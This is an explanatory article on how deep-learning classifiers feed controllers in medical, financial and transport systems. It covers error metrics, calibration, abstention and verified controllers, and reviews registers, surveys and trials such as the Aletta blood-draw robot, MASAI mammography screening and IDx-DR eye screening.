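# Deep-learning perception in medicine, finance and transport: assurance problems and verified controllers

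## How a classifier's label becomes an action

Deep-learning perception is the use of deep neural networks to recognise what a machine's sensors or data feeds pick up, so that other software can act on the result. A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the units' numerical weights until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples, so nobody writes the rules by which the network tells one thing from another. Many such networks are classifiers, which label each input with one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers can test a classifier by counting its mistakes on examples not used in training. It is harder to judge whether the machine around the classifier is safe, because any harm comes from what the machine does with the label.

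*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) opens with examples from medicine, transport and finance: a robot that finds blood vessels and inserts a needle, software that recognises traffic signs, and trading agents that classify market trends.

### Veins, signs and share prices

The medical robot first takes near-infrared images of the forearm, which show the veins just under the skin. Its operator picks a vein, and the robot lowers an ultrasound probe over it. A network then labels the veins and arteries in the ultrasound image, and the robot lines up the needle, follows the arm if it moves, and inserts the needle. If the network labels an artery as a vein, the needle may puncture the artery and cause serious bleeding. If it misses a usable vein, the patient waits longer and may need another attempt, which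 carries its own risks.

For traffic signs, Calinescu and colleagues cite *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019), in which Tabernik and Skočaj trained a network on photographs containing 200 categories of sign. The network outputs a box around each sign it detects, along with a category and a score between 0 and 1. Error rates were below 3%. The network was intended for road authorities' sign inventories, where a mistake leaves a wrong entry in a database. In a car, the same kind of label can set a speed. If the software mistakes a 50 sign for an 80, the driver may speed without a warning, and if it mistakes an 80 for a 50, the car may slow down for no reason in moving traffic.

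*Deep Learning for Financial Applications* (Ozbayoglu, Gudelek and Sezer, 2020) defines algorithmic trading as buying and selling based solely on the decisions of algorithmic models, and surveys many systems in which a forecast triggers the order. *Financial Trading Model with Stock Bar Chart Image Time Series* (Sezer and Ozbayoglu, 2019) describes a simple one. Its classifier takes a 30-by-30-pixel image of a share's price over 30 days and labels it Buy, Hold or Sell. The trading rule is to put all available money into the share on "Buy" and to sell the whole holding on "Sell". A wrong "Buy" loses money if the price falls, and a wrong "Sell" misses a gain.

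The correct label in trading depends partly on how the software's designers define it, whereas whether something is a vein does not. Sezer and Ozbayoglu based the true class on the slope of the price over the fifteen days after each chart ended, so it cannot be known until those days have passed. The true class was "Buy" if the slope was above the 60th percentile of slopes in the training data, "Sell" if it was below the 40th percentile, and "Hold" otherwise.

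Their results also show that a classifier's score may be only loosely related to what its user cares about. The classifier chose the right class 44% to 52% of the time, against 33% for random choice. In a simulation on prices from 2007 to 2012, the trading rule earned an average of 7.20% a year, against 5.86% from buying and holding the same shares. On prices from 2012 to 2017, it earned 5.84%, against 13.25% for buying and holding. The share of profitable trades was almost the same in both periods (about 52% and 53%), but the market was very different. The rule held cash for roughly half of the time, which gives up little return when prices are flat but a lot when they rise for years.

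### The decision loop

In all these systems, the classifier is part of a perception component, which turns sensor readings or data into an estimate of the state of the world. A separate controller chooses an action based on that estimate. Fan and Lin (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, describe the sequence for a mobile robot. Radar, cameras or laser range-finders supply readings, and a network uses them to predict whether the robot is about to collide with another. The controller then chooses between waiting and moving on, and lower-level controllers work the motor, brakes or steering. The action changes the world or the robot's place in it, the sensors take a new reading, and the cycle, called the decision loop, repeats.

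The same classification error can have different consequences depending on where in the sequence of decisions it occurs. Sezer and Ozbayoglu's trading rule ignores a second "Buy" in a row because the first purchase has already used all the capital. A false "Buy" therefore triggers no new purchase if it follows a true "Buy", but commits all the capital if it follows a "Sell".

Actions also affect later inputs. An ultrasound probe that presses on the skin can shift the vein under it, and a car that brakes will photograph the next sign from a different distance and at a different moment. This sometimes helps, because a robot that waits gets another look. But a robot that wrongly moves on may get a correct label too late to use it. In an ordinary test set, the examples are separate, so the label a network gives to one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next.

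### Advice and automatic action

A classifier's label may go to a person, who decides what to do, or it may trigger an action directly. European rules allow both for intelligent speed assistance, a system that informs drivers of the speed limit and has been compulsory in new cars in the EU since 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) calls the legal maximum on the road the "applicable" speed limit, and the system's label, which it obtains from signs, maps or both, the "perceived" speed limit. A manufacturer may fit a warning function, which alerts a driver who exceeds the perceived limit, or a speed control function, which is designed to keep the car within that limit.

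With the warning function, a misread sign causes a needless alert or a missing one, and a driver who has seen the sign can ignore the system. With the control function, the car itself slows down. The regulation limits the damage with two rules that apply whether or not the label is right. The driver must be able to override the control by pressing the accelerator harder, and the control may not slow the car at more than 3 m/s².

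Leaving the decision to a person does not fully solve the problem, however. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports on tests of speed assistance in three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation. All three cars displayed limits that do not exist in British law, such as 5, 15 and 100 miles per hour. When the system only advises, Thatcham worries that drivers who keep getting wrong limits will stop trusting it and switch it off, and so lose its benefit when it is right. Thatcham's more immediate worry is about automatic action, because in a car that also has adaptive cruise control, an implausible limit could cause harsh braking or acceleration.

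*AI-Enabled, Ultrasound-Guided Handheld Robotic Device for Femoral Vascular Access* (2021) presents an intermediate arrangement, in which a clinician holds the device against the patient. The software finds the blood vessels in the ultrasound image, guides the clinician to a good insertion point, and calculates the needle's angle and depth. The needle moves only when the clinician triggers it, so the clinician can veto the insertion, but this is hardly a full check on the angle and depth. According to the 2026 survey *A Review and Perspective of Techniques for Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound Acquisitions*, guiding an instrument into the body calls for stricter safety guarantees than diagnostic scanning, because errors directly affect how the tool meets the tissue. Such systems typically need cautious fallback behaviour and a quick way for the physician to take over.

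### What a classifier's scores count

The basic record of a classifier's mistakes is the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often inputs of each true class receive each label. The rows are usually the true classes and the columns the labels, so correct answers lie on the diagonal. For a classifier that only raises an alarm or stays silent, the table has four cells and can be summarized by sensitivity, the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm, and specificity, the share of harmless cases that do not.

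Neither rate gives the probability that an alarm is true. That depends also on the base rate, which is how common the dangerous class is among the cases the system meets. Suppose that a classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 95%, and that 1% of cases are dangerous. Among 10,000 cases the expected counts are these:

| True state | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
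| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 alarms, 95 (about 16%) are true. In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *b*, the share of true alarms is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). Harmless cases are so numerous here that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. The absence of an alarm is very reliable, since only 5 of the 9,410 cases without one are dangerous. Overall accuracy is not a useful guide, because the classifier is right in 95% of cases and a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99%.

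A controller that brakes at every alarm would brake unnecessarily five times out of six. The action determines whether that is tolerable. A warehouse robot can pause for a few seconds with little disruption, but a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger.

Fan and Lin give an example matrix for their colliding robots in which the base rate is higher. The network flags 200 of 210 real collisions, a sensitivity of about 95%, and wrongly flags 290 of 2,290 harmless encounters. So 200 of 490 alarms are true, or 41%. If a quarter of encounters were dangerous and the network's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 71% of alarms would be true. A developer who tests on a set with many dangerous cases, perhaps because rare events are hard to study otherwise, will therefore see a much higher share of true alarms than the user does.

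With more classes, the matrix grows quickly and there are fewer examples per cell. A matrix for 200 categories of sign has 40,000 cells. Tabernik and Skočaj had about 13,000 examples of signs, and their minimum for including a category was only 20. When the overall error rate is below 3%, the rate on a rare sign can still be much higher, and a car maker cannot tell from the overall rate whether the network mixes up two parking signs or two speed limits.

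Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one case. The EU regulation requires speed assistance to have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test drive, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. Thatcham instead measured how often the systems were correct when the limit changed. Autocar reports that the worst of the three cars tested was right for 91.3% of the distance, enough to meet the EU's overall threshold, but at only 74.3% of the changes. The best scored 98.39% by distance and 90.3% by changes. Long stretches under one limit easily raise the distance score, but drivers need the information most when the limit changes. Thatcham's measure is better for judging the system because it more closely reflects the moments when the label affects an action.

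### Confidence and abstention

A classifier normally outputs a number for every class. The numbers add up to one, and the class with the highest number becomes the label. That highest number, the classifier's confidence, is often a poor estimate of the probability that the label is right if the network has not been adjusted after training. In a well-calibrated classifier, confidence matches how often the labels are right, so about 80% of the labels given with 80% confidence are correct. Engineers can improve calibration after training, for instance by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single fitted number before turning them into probabilities.

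A controller can use calibrated confidence to decide how far to trust a label. In their experiments, Calinescu and colleagues treated labels with confidence above 0.8 as more trustworthy than those below it. They compare this to a doctor who knows from past cases how often a diagnosis is right when the symptoms are familiar, or when the doctor is well rested, and uses that knowledge to decide when to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Declining to act on a label and handing the case to a person or a safe default is called abstention. Similarly, a speed assistance system must give the driver a distinct signal when it has no perceived limit, and if it displays an assumed limit, it must put a question mark next to the number.

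The "Hold" label in the trading example is an ordinary class, although it looks like abstention, and the classifier can be confidently wrong about whether "Hold" is the correct label. Abstention requires someone to be available to receive each referred case and spend time on it. Calibration does not protect against a confident mistake in a single case, because it describes averages over many cases like those on which the engineers measured it.

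### Vouching for the whole system

Assurance means giving people good grounds for confidence that a system will behave acceptably. An assurance case sets out those grounds as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For example, the European Commission's requirements for reading speed signs apply to signs that are not significantly damaged or covered and are in plain view for at least one second, when there is no blinding sunlight and no fog, heavy rain or snow that affects visibility, so a car that meets the requirements may still misread a snow-covered sign.

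An assurance case usually has to support a system-level property, a statement about what the whole system does. For example, Calinescu and colleagues require a mobile robot to have a probability of at least 0.9 of completing its journey without a collision. The confusion matrix alone cannot establish this, because the probability also depends on how often other robots cross the path and on what the controller does after each label.

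Engineers can sometimes prove such properties of ordinary software by formal verification, a mathematical check that a program meets its specification. Calinescu and colleagues point out that the long-established methods do not work on deep neural networks, and that the methods developed for networks mostly check only whether small changes to an input would change its label. A network can pass that check on an image it has labelled incorrectly.

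One approach is to accept that the network will make errors and to design the controller to account for them. A verified controller comes with a mathematical proof that it meets stated system-level properties, given a model of the system and its perception errors. DeepDECS, a method proposed by Calinescu and colleagues, builds such controllers using a classifier's error rates on a test set. The real system may lack the proven properties if it meets cases unlike those in the test set, or if its errors come in runs but the model treats them as independent. All three sectors therefore need to establish what someone must know about the classifier before vouching for the system.

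## What registers and surveys show about use in the three sectors

How much evidence a classifier needs depends partly on how widely it is used and on whether anyone checks its labels before acting on them. No single source covers both for all three sectors. Medicine has a public list of authorised devices, and finance has regulators' surveys of firms. Transport figures come mostly from operators, which count different things.

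### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed all 1,614 entries in the version last updated in September 2026. The authorisations date from 1995 to June 2026, with about 60% from 2023 or later. The annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

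Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries (76%), followed by cardiovascular medicine (9.5%) and neurology (4.5%). Entries are categorized by the FDA panel that led the review. Lee and Youn point out in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* that a device reviewed by the radiology panel may be used well outside a radiology department.

Each entry is an authorisation, so a product appears again whenever a new version is separately authorised. Alshahrani merged entries with the same manufacturer and a similar name, which left 1,195 devices. The company Aidoc had 35 entries under six product names, mostly because it obtained separate clearances for software that looks for different conditions.

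Many of the entries are not classifiers. About a quarter are imaging machines, such as ultrasound, CT and MRI scanners, in which AI typically sharpens the image, removes noise or helps with positioning. This software produces no label to enter in a confusion matrix, but it can still contribute to a wrong diagnosis, because a doctor or another program reads the image it has altered.

In *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,016 authorisations by what the AI does. According to AuntMinnie's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, they began with the FDA's product codes, which group similar devices, and checked whether every device under a code must have the same function. The code for radiological triage software, for example, specifies both the data type (images) and the function (triage). The most common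 use was quantitative image analysis, such as measuring an organ, although its share had recently fallen. More than 100 devices used AI to generate data.

The list does not show how many of the devices contain a deep neural network, because it gives only the date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code. The 42 entries from before 2016 predate the widespread use of deep learning in medical devices, and even for newer products the public summaries often describe the algorithm in generic terms.

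The list is also incomplete, as the FDA said when launching it. The agency finds devices mainly by searching its public documents for AI-related terms, so it can miss a product whose documents barely mention AI. It also updates the list irregularly. Lenz (2025), in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, notes that it made no updates between September 2024 and July 2025.

Counts published in different years can't be reliably compared. Golshani and Joseph, in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, cite an early review that found 64 devices up to 2020. The current list has 232 entries from before 2020. Much of the difference must come from how people searched and what they counted, since the FDA issued all 232 authorizations before the review's cutoff date.

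An entry shows that a company is allowed to sell a device, but not that any hospital has bought it. About 96% of the entries went through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The list contains no error rates or other information on clinical performance, and it does not record recalls or injuries, so readers cannot use it to tell which devices have harmed patients.

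### Devices that decide without a clinician

The FDA's list has no column for autonomy either, so researchers have to judge it from other documents. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making*, a MEDINFO 2025 conference paper, did this for a sample of devices, most of which worked on images. It classed 52% as assistive, meaning a user must confirm or approve the AI's output. Another 27% provided information autonomously, and 21% made a decision autonomously.

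A fifth is a surprisingly large share, but a device can make a decision alone without diagnosing or treating anyone. In 2018 the FDA authorised software that examines CT scans for signs of a blocked large blood vessel in the brain and notifies the stroke team. Alshahrani counts 85 later clearances under the same product code. Such software decides alone whom to alert, but doctors still read the scan before they treat the patient. A false alarm takes up some of their time. If the software misses a blockage, the scan stays in the ordinary queue, as it would have without the software, but the delay could be longer if staff have come to take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

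Few devices give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. The best-known example is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and tells a clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist, who examines the patient before any treatment. The FDA's ophthalmic panel led the review for only 10 of the 1,614 entries, which suggests that eye-screening devices of this type make up less than 1% of the total.

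### AI in financial firms

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had responses from 118 firms, 75% of which were using AI. The firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the software could make a range of decisions but was meant to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous.

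The two regulators published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms were using AI. The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered questions about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by choosing and taking a series of actions. Of these firms, 80% had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support decisions. Some 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

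The 2% in both surveys is a coincidence, because the 2024 figure is a share of use cases and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, or about two of the 105. A large bank with dozens of AI systems would count once in the 2026 figure if a single agent had broad autonomy. That figure also covers only agents, and an ordinary classifier that blocks a card payment without human approval may not be one. The figure therefore does not mean that 98% of firms leave every decision to people.

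The same caution applies to trading. At most 9% of the firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments. 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on coverage in the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. But ordinary trading algorithms have long placed orders without a person approving each one, so a firm may keep people in charge of its strategy while its software trades thousands of times a day.

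Classifiers have several common uses in finance:

- **Fraud:** software labels a payment as suspicious or normal, and the bank may then hold it. In the 2024 survey, 33% of firms used AI to detect fraud.
- **Credit:** a model estimates whether an applicant will repay, and the lender accepts, refuses or refers the application.
- **Documents:** software sorts forms and reports by type, or picks out the passages that an employee needs.
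- **Markets:** a model forecasts whether a price will rise or fall, as in the Buy, Hold and Sell example above.

Ozbayoglu and colleagues' survey of research includes deep-learning systems for all these areas, but firms often use simpler models. In 2024 the most common type was gradient boosting, with 32% of use cases. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of those before it, and works well on tables of customer or payment data. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, made up 10%. Older kinds of neural network were among a wide variety of other models, all far less common than gradient boosting. A survey of "AI" in finance therefore mostly covers systems other than deep-learning perception, though they raise much the same problem of turning an uncertain label into an action.

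FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ran a comparable survey of about 400 institutions in late 2024 and early 2025. About half were using AI or developing their first applications, and those already using it had an average of five applications in operation and nine in development. Adoption looks lower than in Britain, but the mix of firms could easily explain the difference. British regulators warn against close comparison even between their own surveys, because the respondents and the questions changed.

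All these answers come from the firms themselves, and some firms know little about the systems they describe. In 2024, 46% of British respondents said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it. By 2026 outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material to their business. 凤凰网财经 reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. A firm can therefore truthfully report that it uses a fraud classifier without knowing how often the classifier is wrong about its own customers.

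In 2024, 88% of firms using AI said they monitored measures such as accuracy and sensitivity. In 2026 nearly all the full-survey respondents had a firm-wide AI policy, but DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring, and around half carried out periodic reviews. The surveys show whether firms measure errors, but not how many they find or what those errors cost.

### Cars, aircraft and trains

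Road vehicles range from cars that warn the driver to taxis without drivers. With driver assistance, a person remains responsible for watching the road, even if the car steers and brakes for long periods. A driverless taxi has to handle every situation within its operational design domain by itself or stop safely. Control-room staff may advise it but do not normally steer it.

Driverless taxis are few but no longer experimental. In December 2025, Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, recalled 3,067 vehicles. The company was expanding quickly, so that number is already out of date. In China, Baidu said its Apollo Go service was providing more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025. These figures can't be used to compare fleet sizes, because one is a number of vehicles and the other a number of rides. Neither gives the distance driven, which would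 be a better measure of exposure to danger.

Driver assistance is far more common. In the United States, a partnership of car makers and the federal road safety agency found that more than 90% of the 2023 models in its data had automatic emergency braking. In the EU, every new car must have the speed assistance described above. But these counts do not show how many cars depend on a neural network. Emergency braking can work from radar with conventional software, and speed assistance may rely on maps alone. The counts also include systems that drivers have switched off.

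In aviation and rail, automatic operation is much older than neural perception. Airliners can land automatically by following radio signals from the runway, without recognising it in an image. Airbus tested image recognition as an alternative, and by 2020 an A350 had used it to help taxi, take off and land automatically on test flights with pilots on board.

Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s. They mostly run on closed tracks, where signalling equipment detects whether the line ahead is clear. Main-line trains encounter level crossings, animals and people on the track, so cameras and a neural network that can recognise obstacles are more useful to them. In 2021 Deutsche Bahn and its partners demonstrated such sensors on a suburban train in Hamburg. A count of driverless trains would greatly overstate the use of deep learning, because most of those trains do not need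 it.

### Comparing autonomy across the sectors

The available percentages have different denominators and different definitions of autonomy:

| Source | What it counts | Share in the most autonomous category |
|---|---|---|
| *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* | Medical devices in a sample | 21% make a decision autonomously |
| Bank of England, 2024 | AI use cases in 118 firms | 2% are fully autonomous |
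| DIGIT, on the 2026 survey | 105 firms | 2% have a broadly autonomous agent |

The table's percentages depend on what counts as autonomous, so they don't show that medicine is ten times as autonomous as finance. A triage program may count as autonomous because it sends an alert, while a financial system that sends difficult cases to an employee counts as only semi-autonomous even if it settles thousands of easy ones alone. A similar percentage for road vehicles would be tiny, because the roughly 3,000 driverless taxis are only about one in 100,000 of the vehicles on American roads. Yet each taxi makes every immediate driving decision without a person on board.

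The time available for a check explains some of the difference. A radiologist can look at a scan again, and a bank can often hold a payment until an employee has reviewed it. When a car is approaching a pedestrian, there is no time for such a review, so a developer who removes the driver has to rely almost entirely on the software and the vehicle for protection.

Autonomous systems may also make a large number of decisions even when they are a small share of use cases. A fraud filter that checks a million payments a day counts as one use case, and so does a tool that sorts a few dozen letters. Authorisations, survey answers and vehicle counts do not show how many decisions each system makes, how often it is wrong or how much harm follows, all of which are needed to estimate the risk.

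## Medicine: patient trials and records from clinical use

Trials on patients can supply some of the numbers that registers lack. Researchers testing a classifier count wrong labels, but in a trial of the whole system they count outcomes, such as whether a needle reaches a vein or whether a woman develops a cancer that screening missed. The results depend on which patients the researchers count and on everything between label and outcome, including patients who move and doctors who overrule the software.

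### The Aletta blood-draw robot

In August 2026 the FDA authorised the Aletta, made by the Dutch company Vitestro, as the first standalone robot to draw blood from an arm without hands-on help from an operator. The authorisation covers adults in outpatient clinics. A phlebotomist, a person trained to draw blood, starts each session and may supervise up to three machines at once.

Like the needle robot described above, the Aletta looks for veins with near-infrared light and then with an ultrasound probe, which shows their depth, width and direction. Doppler ultrasound, which detects moving blood, distinguishes veins from arteries. Because this check relies on blood flow rather than the vessel's shape in the image, one misleading image is less likely to cause both checks to fail. If the robot finds no suitable vein, it abstains and the patient goes to a phlebotomist. Otherwise it tightens a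 tourniquet, inserts the needle, fills the tubes and applies a bandage. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw stops.

The best public evidence comes from a trial that Giesen and colleagues ran in three Dutch outpatient departments in 2025. According to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), they screened 1,743 patients. The robot found no suitable vein in 110 of them, and the other 1,633 enrolled. It drew blood at the first stick in 94.5% of those enrolled, which gives these approximate counts:

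| Outcome | People | Share of those screened |
|---|---|---|
| Blood drawn at the first stick | 1,543 | 88.5% |
| First stick failed | 90 | 5.2% |
| No suitable vein found, no stick | 110 | 6.3% |

The success rate is therefore 94.5% of attempts, or 88.5% of patients if those declined count as failures. The first figure is useful for estimating a patient's chance of a wasted needle stick, but a clinic manager planning staff needs the second, because a person must see every patient for whom the machine doesn't succeed. If three machines each handled ten patients an hour, three or four of the 30 would still need a phlebotomist, perhaps the one watching the machines.

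Either figure alone could mislead. Vitestro could raise the success rate per attempt by making the robot accept only large, shallow veins, but it would then reject more patients. The FDA's announcement gives only the more favourable comparison, that the robot's success was comparable to or better than that of trained phlebotomists "when it proceeds with a stick". The announcement included no success rates, study size or confidence intervals, according to Patient Care Online's *FDA Authorizes Aletta Robotic Blood Draw Device for Outpatient Use* (2026).

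The Dutch trial had no comparison group treated by phlebotomists, so Giesen and colleagues compared their result with published success rates, which run from 93% to 97% for trained American phlebotomists. The robot's advantage looks larger among patients who described their own veins as difficult, where it succeeded 92.7% of the time, against a typical 75% to 85% for manual draws. But the robot had already ruled out 110 people, probably including many with the hardest veins, whereas a phlebotomist may have to try them. This selection could explain part of the difference.

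Albert (2025), writing in the magazine CAP TODAY, reported earlier and more favourable results from the same research programme, with a 99% success rate among patients with difficult veins and no adverse events related to the device. The overall success rate was 95%, almost the same as in the later paper. Small subgroups vary a lot by chance, and the two analyses may have covered different patients or versions of the robot. According to the programme's registration, *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* (2023), Vitestro would keep improving the technology during the study.

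The registration also defines success in two ways. In most phases of the programme, a first attempt succeeds if any blood flows into the tubes. In the last phase, all the tubes must be full enough and the patient must not need a second stick. A draw that stops halfway meets only the first definition, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition applies.

The researchers excluded some patients, including pregnant women, people who could not follow instructions, and people with tattoos or extensive scars at both elbows. If they did so before screening, even 88.5% overstates the share of all outpatients whom the robot could serve.

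The three sites were an academic hospital and two large teaching hospitals. In Clinical Chemistry's *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026), a podcast about the trial, Giesen argues that the robot would probably perform similarly elsewhere because it worked well across age and weight groups. That is reasonable evidence that it works for patients of different ages and weights, but it comes from only three sites in one country. With an average of about 540 enrolled patients per site, a difference of two percentage points between two sites could easily be due to chance, so the trial could not reliably detect modest differences between hospitals.

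Vitestro had a strong interest in the result. The trial's entry in the Dutch register onderzoekmetmensen.nl, *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing* (2022), lists the company as sponsor and funder. Giesen, who designed the trial, is the company's chief medical officer. One co-author, Brooke Katzman, works at Mayo Clinic, which MedTech Dive lists among Vitestro's investors. An independent trial that randomly assigned patients to the robot or a phlebotomist would be much stronger evidence.

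### Rare harms and hidden algorithms

Adverse events occurred in 0.6% of draws, or about ten people. All were mild. The Pathologist's *Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care* (2026) mentions minor bruising and vasovagal reactions, in which a patient feels faint or passes out. According to the registration, the researchers planned only a week of passive follow-up, so they could have missed bruises that patients did not report.

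A trial of this size cannot rule out rare serious injuries. When an event does not occur in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is approximately 3/*n*. For 1,633 draws without a serious injury, the limit is about 1 in 540. At that rate, there would be almost two serious injuries a day if the robot treated every patient at Mayo Clinic's main outpatient centre, which sees about 1,000 patients a day. The true rate may be far lower.

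The first-stick rate also leaves out some important errors. In *Robotic Phlebotomy Trial* (Bristow, 2026), the hospital investigator Thijs van Holten says that staff still identify patients and choose tubes by hand, and that errors are most likely at these steps. If blood goes into a tube with another patient's name on it, a doctor could treat the wrong person even if the robot performed perfectly.

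Vitestro has disclosed little about its use of neural networks. Its co-founder Toon Overbeeke told Bristow (2025), in *The Robot Will Now Take Your Blood*, that "AI algorithms" assess the ultrasound image and determine a vein's location, depth and suitability. The interview does not give the type of algorithm, its training data or its error rates. The FDA's announcement does not mention AI, so the agency, which uses keyword searches to update its AI list, could easily miss the robot.

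The trial is still informative, because researchers can count successful draws without knowing how the software recognises a vein. But the result applies only to the versions they tested. If Vitestro replaced the algorithm, an outsider could not tell from the old success rate whether the new algorithm would confuse different vessels or decline different patients. An engineer also could not use that rate to design a better controller, since a failed draw might result from a wrong label, a poorly aimed needle or a vein that moved.

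### Mammograms with one reader or two

Unlike the Aletta trial, the Swedish mammography trial MASAI had a comparison group. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so every examination had at least one human reader. Radiologists made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more tests.

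Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening with Standard Double Reading Without AI*, followed the women for two years. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due:

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
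| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of both kinds. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not come from calling back many more healthy women. In an earlier analysis by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings.

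The sensitivity figures probably make the benefit to patients look larger than it was. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and earlier treatment may have helped those women. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises measured sensitivity but doesn't help the patient, who may be treated unnecessarily.

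Interval cancers are a better measure of what screening missed, and there were 12% fewer of them with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it met that standard. The trial therefore supports using the system to save radiologists' time without a large loss of safety, but it is weaker evidence that AI prevents interval cancers.

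The trial's results reflect how carefully a radiologist reads an image after seeing a low risk score and how two radiologists respond to a high one. Running the software on old mammograms could have measured its accuracy but not these reactions. The trial tested only one AI product in one part of Sweden, however, and image classifiers can lose accuracy at hospitals with different equipment or patients.

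### Eye screening without a clinician

IDx-DR, the eye-screening system described above, works without a human reader. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness without timely treatment. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites in the trial that led to the system's authorisation, *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*.

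The sites' own staff took the photographs after a few hours of training, and most had never taken such photographs before. This made the test more realistic than one using images by professional photographers. For the correct answers, the researchers used an independent reading centre's grades of more detailed images of the same eyes.

The reading centre could grade 852 participants, and IDx-DR gave a result for 819 (96%) of them. It detected 173 of the 198 cases of more than mild disease in this group, a sensitivity of 87%. It wrongly flagged 65 of the other 621 participants, so its specificity was about 90%. Of its 238 referrals, 173 (73%) were correct. In a clinic where only 5% of patients had the disease, about 31% of referrals would be correct at the same error rates.

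A false referral sends a patient to an unnecessary specialist appointment. A missed case can be worse, because the clinic tells the patient to come back in a year and no clinician looks at the photograph in the meantime. The disease usually progresses slowly, so regular screening gives the system another chance to detect it, but only if the patient returns.

Abstentions can become a serious burden when conditions are poor. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied a different system, developed by Google, in Thai clinics. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images for poor quality. Some clinics had no room they could darken properly, and nurses often had little time to retake photographs. A patient without a usable image might have to travel to a specialist on another day,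 even if a nurse could see that the eye looked healthy.

Rejecting a blurred image is safer than guessing, but a clinic has to count the patients whose images are rejected. If software rejects 20% of patients and correctly classifies 95% of the rest, only 76% of all patients receive a correct result. The rejected patients may also be at higher risk, since cataracts, which are common in older people with diabetes, can blur photographs of the retina.

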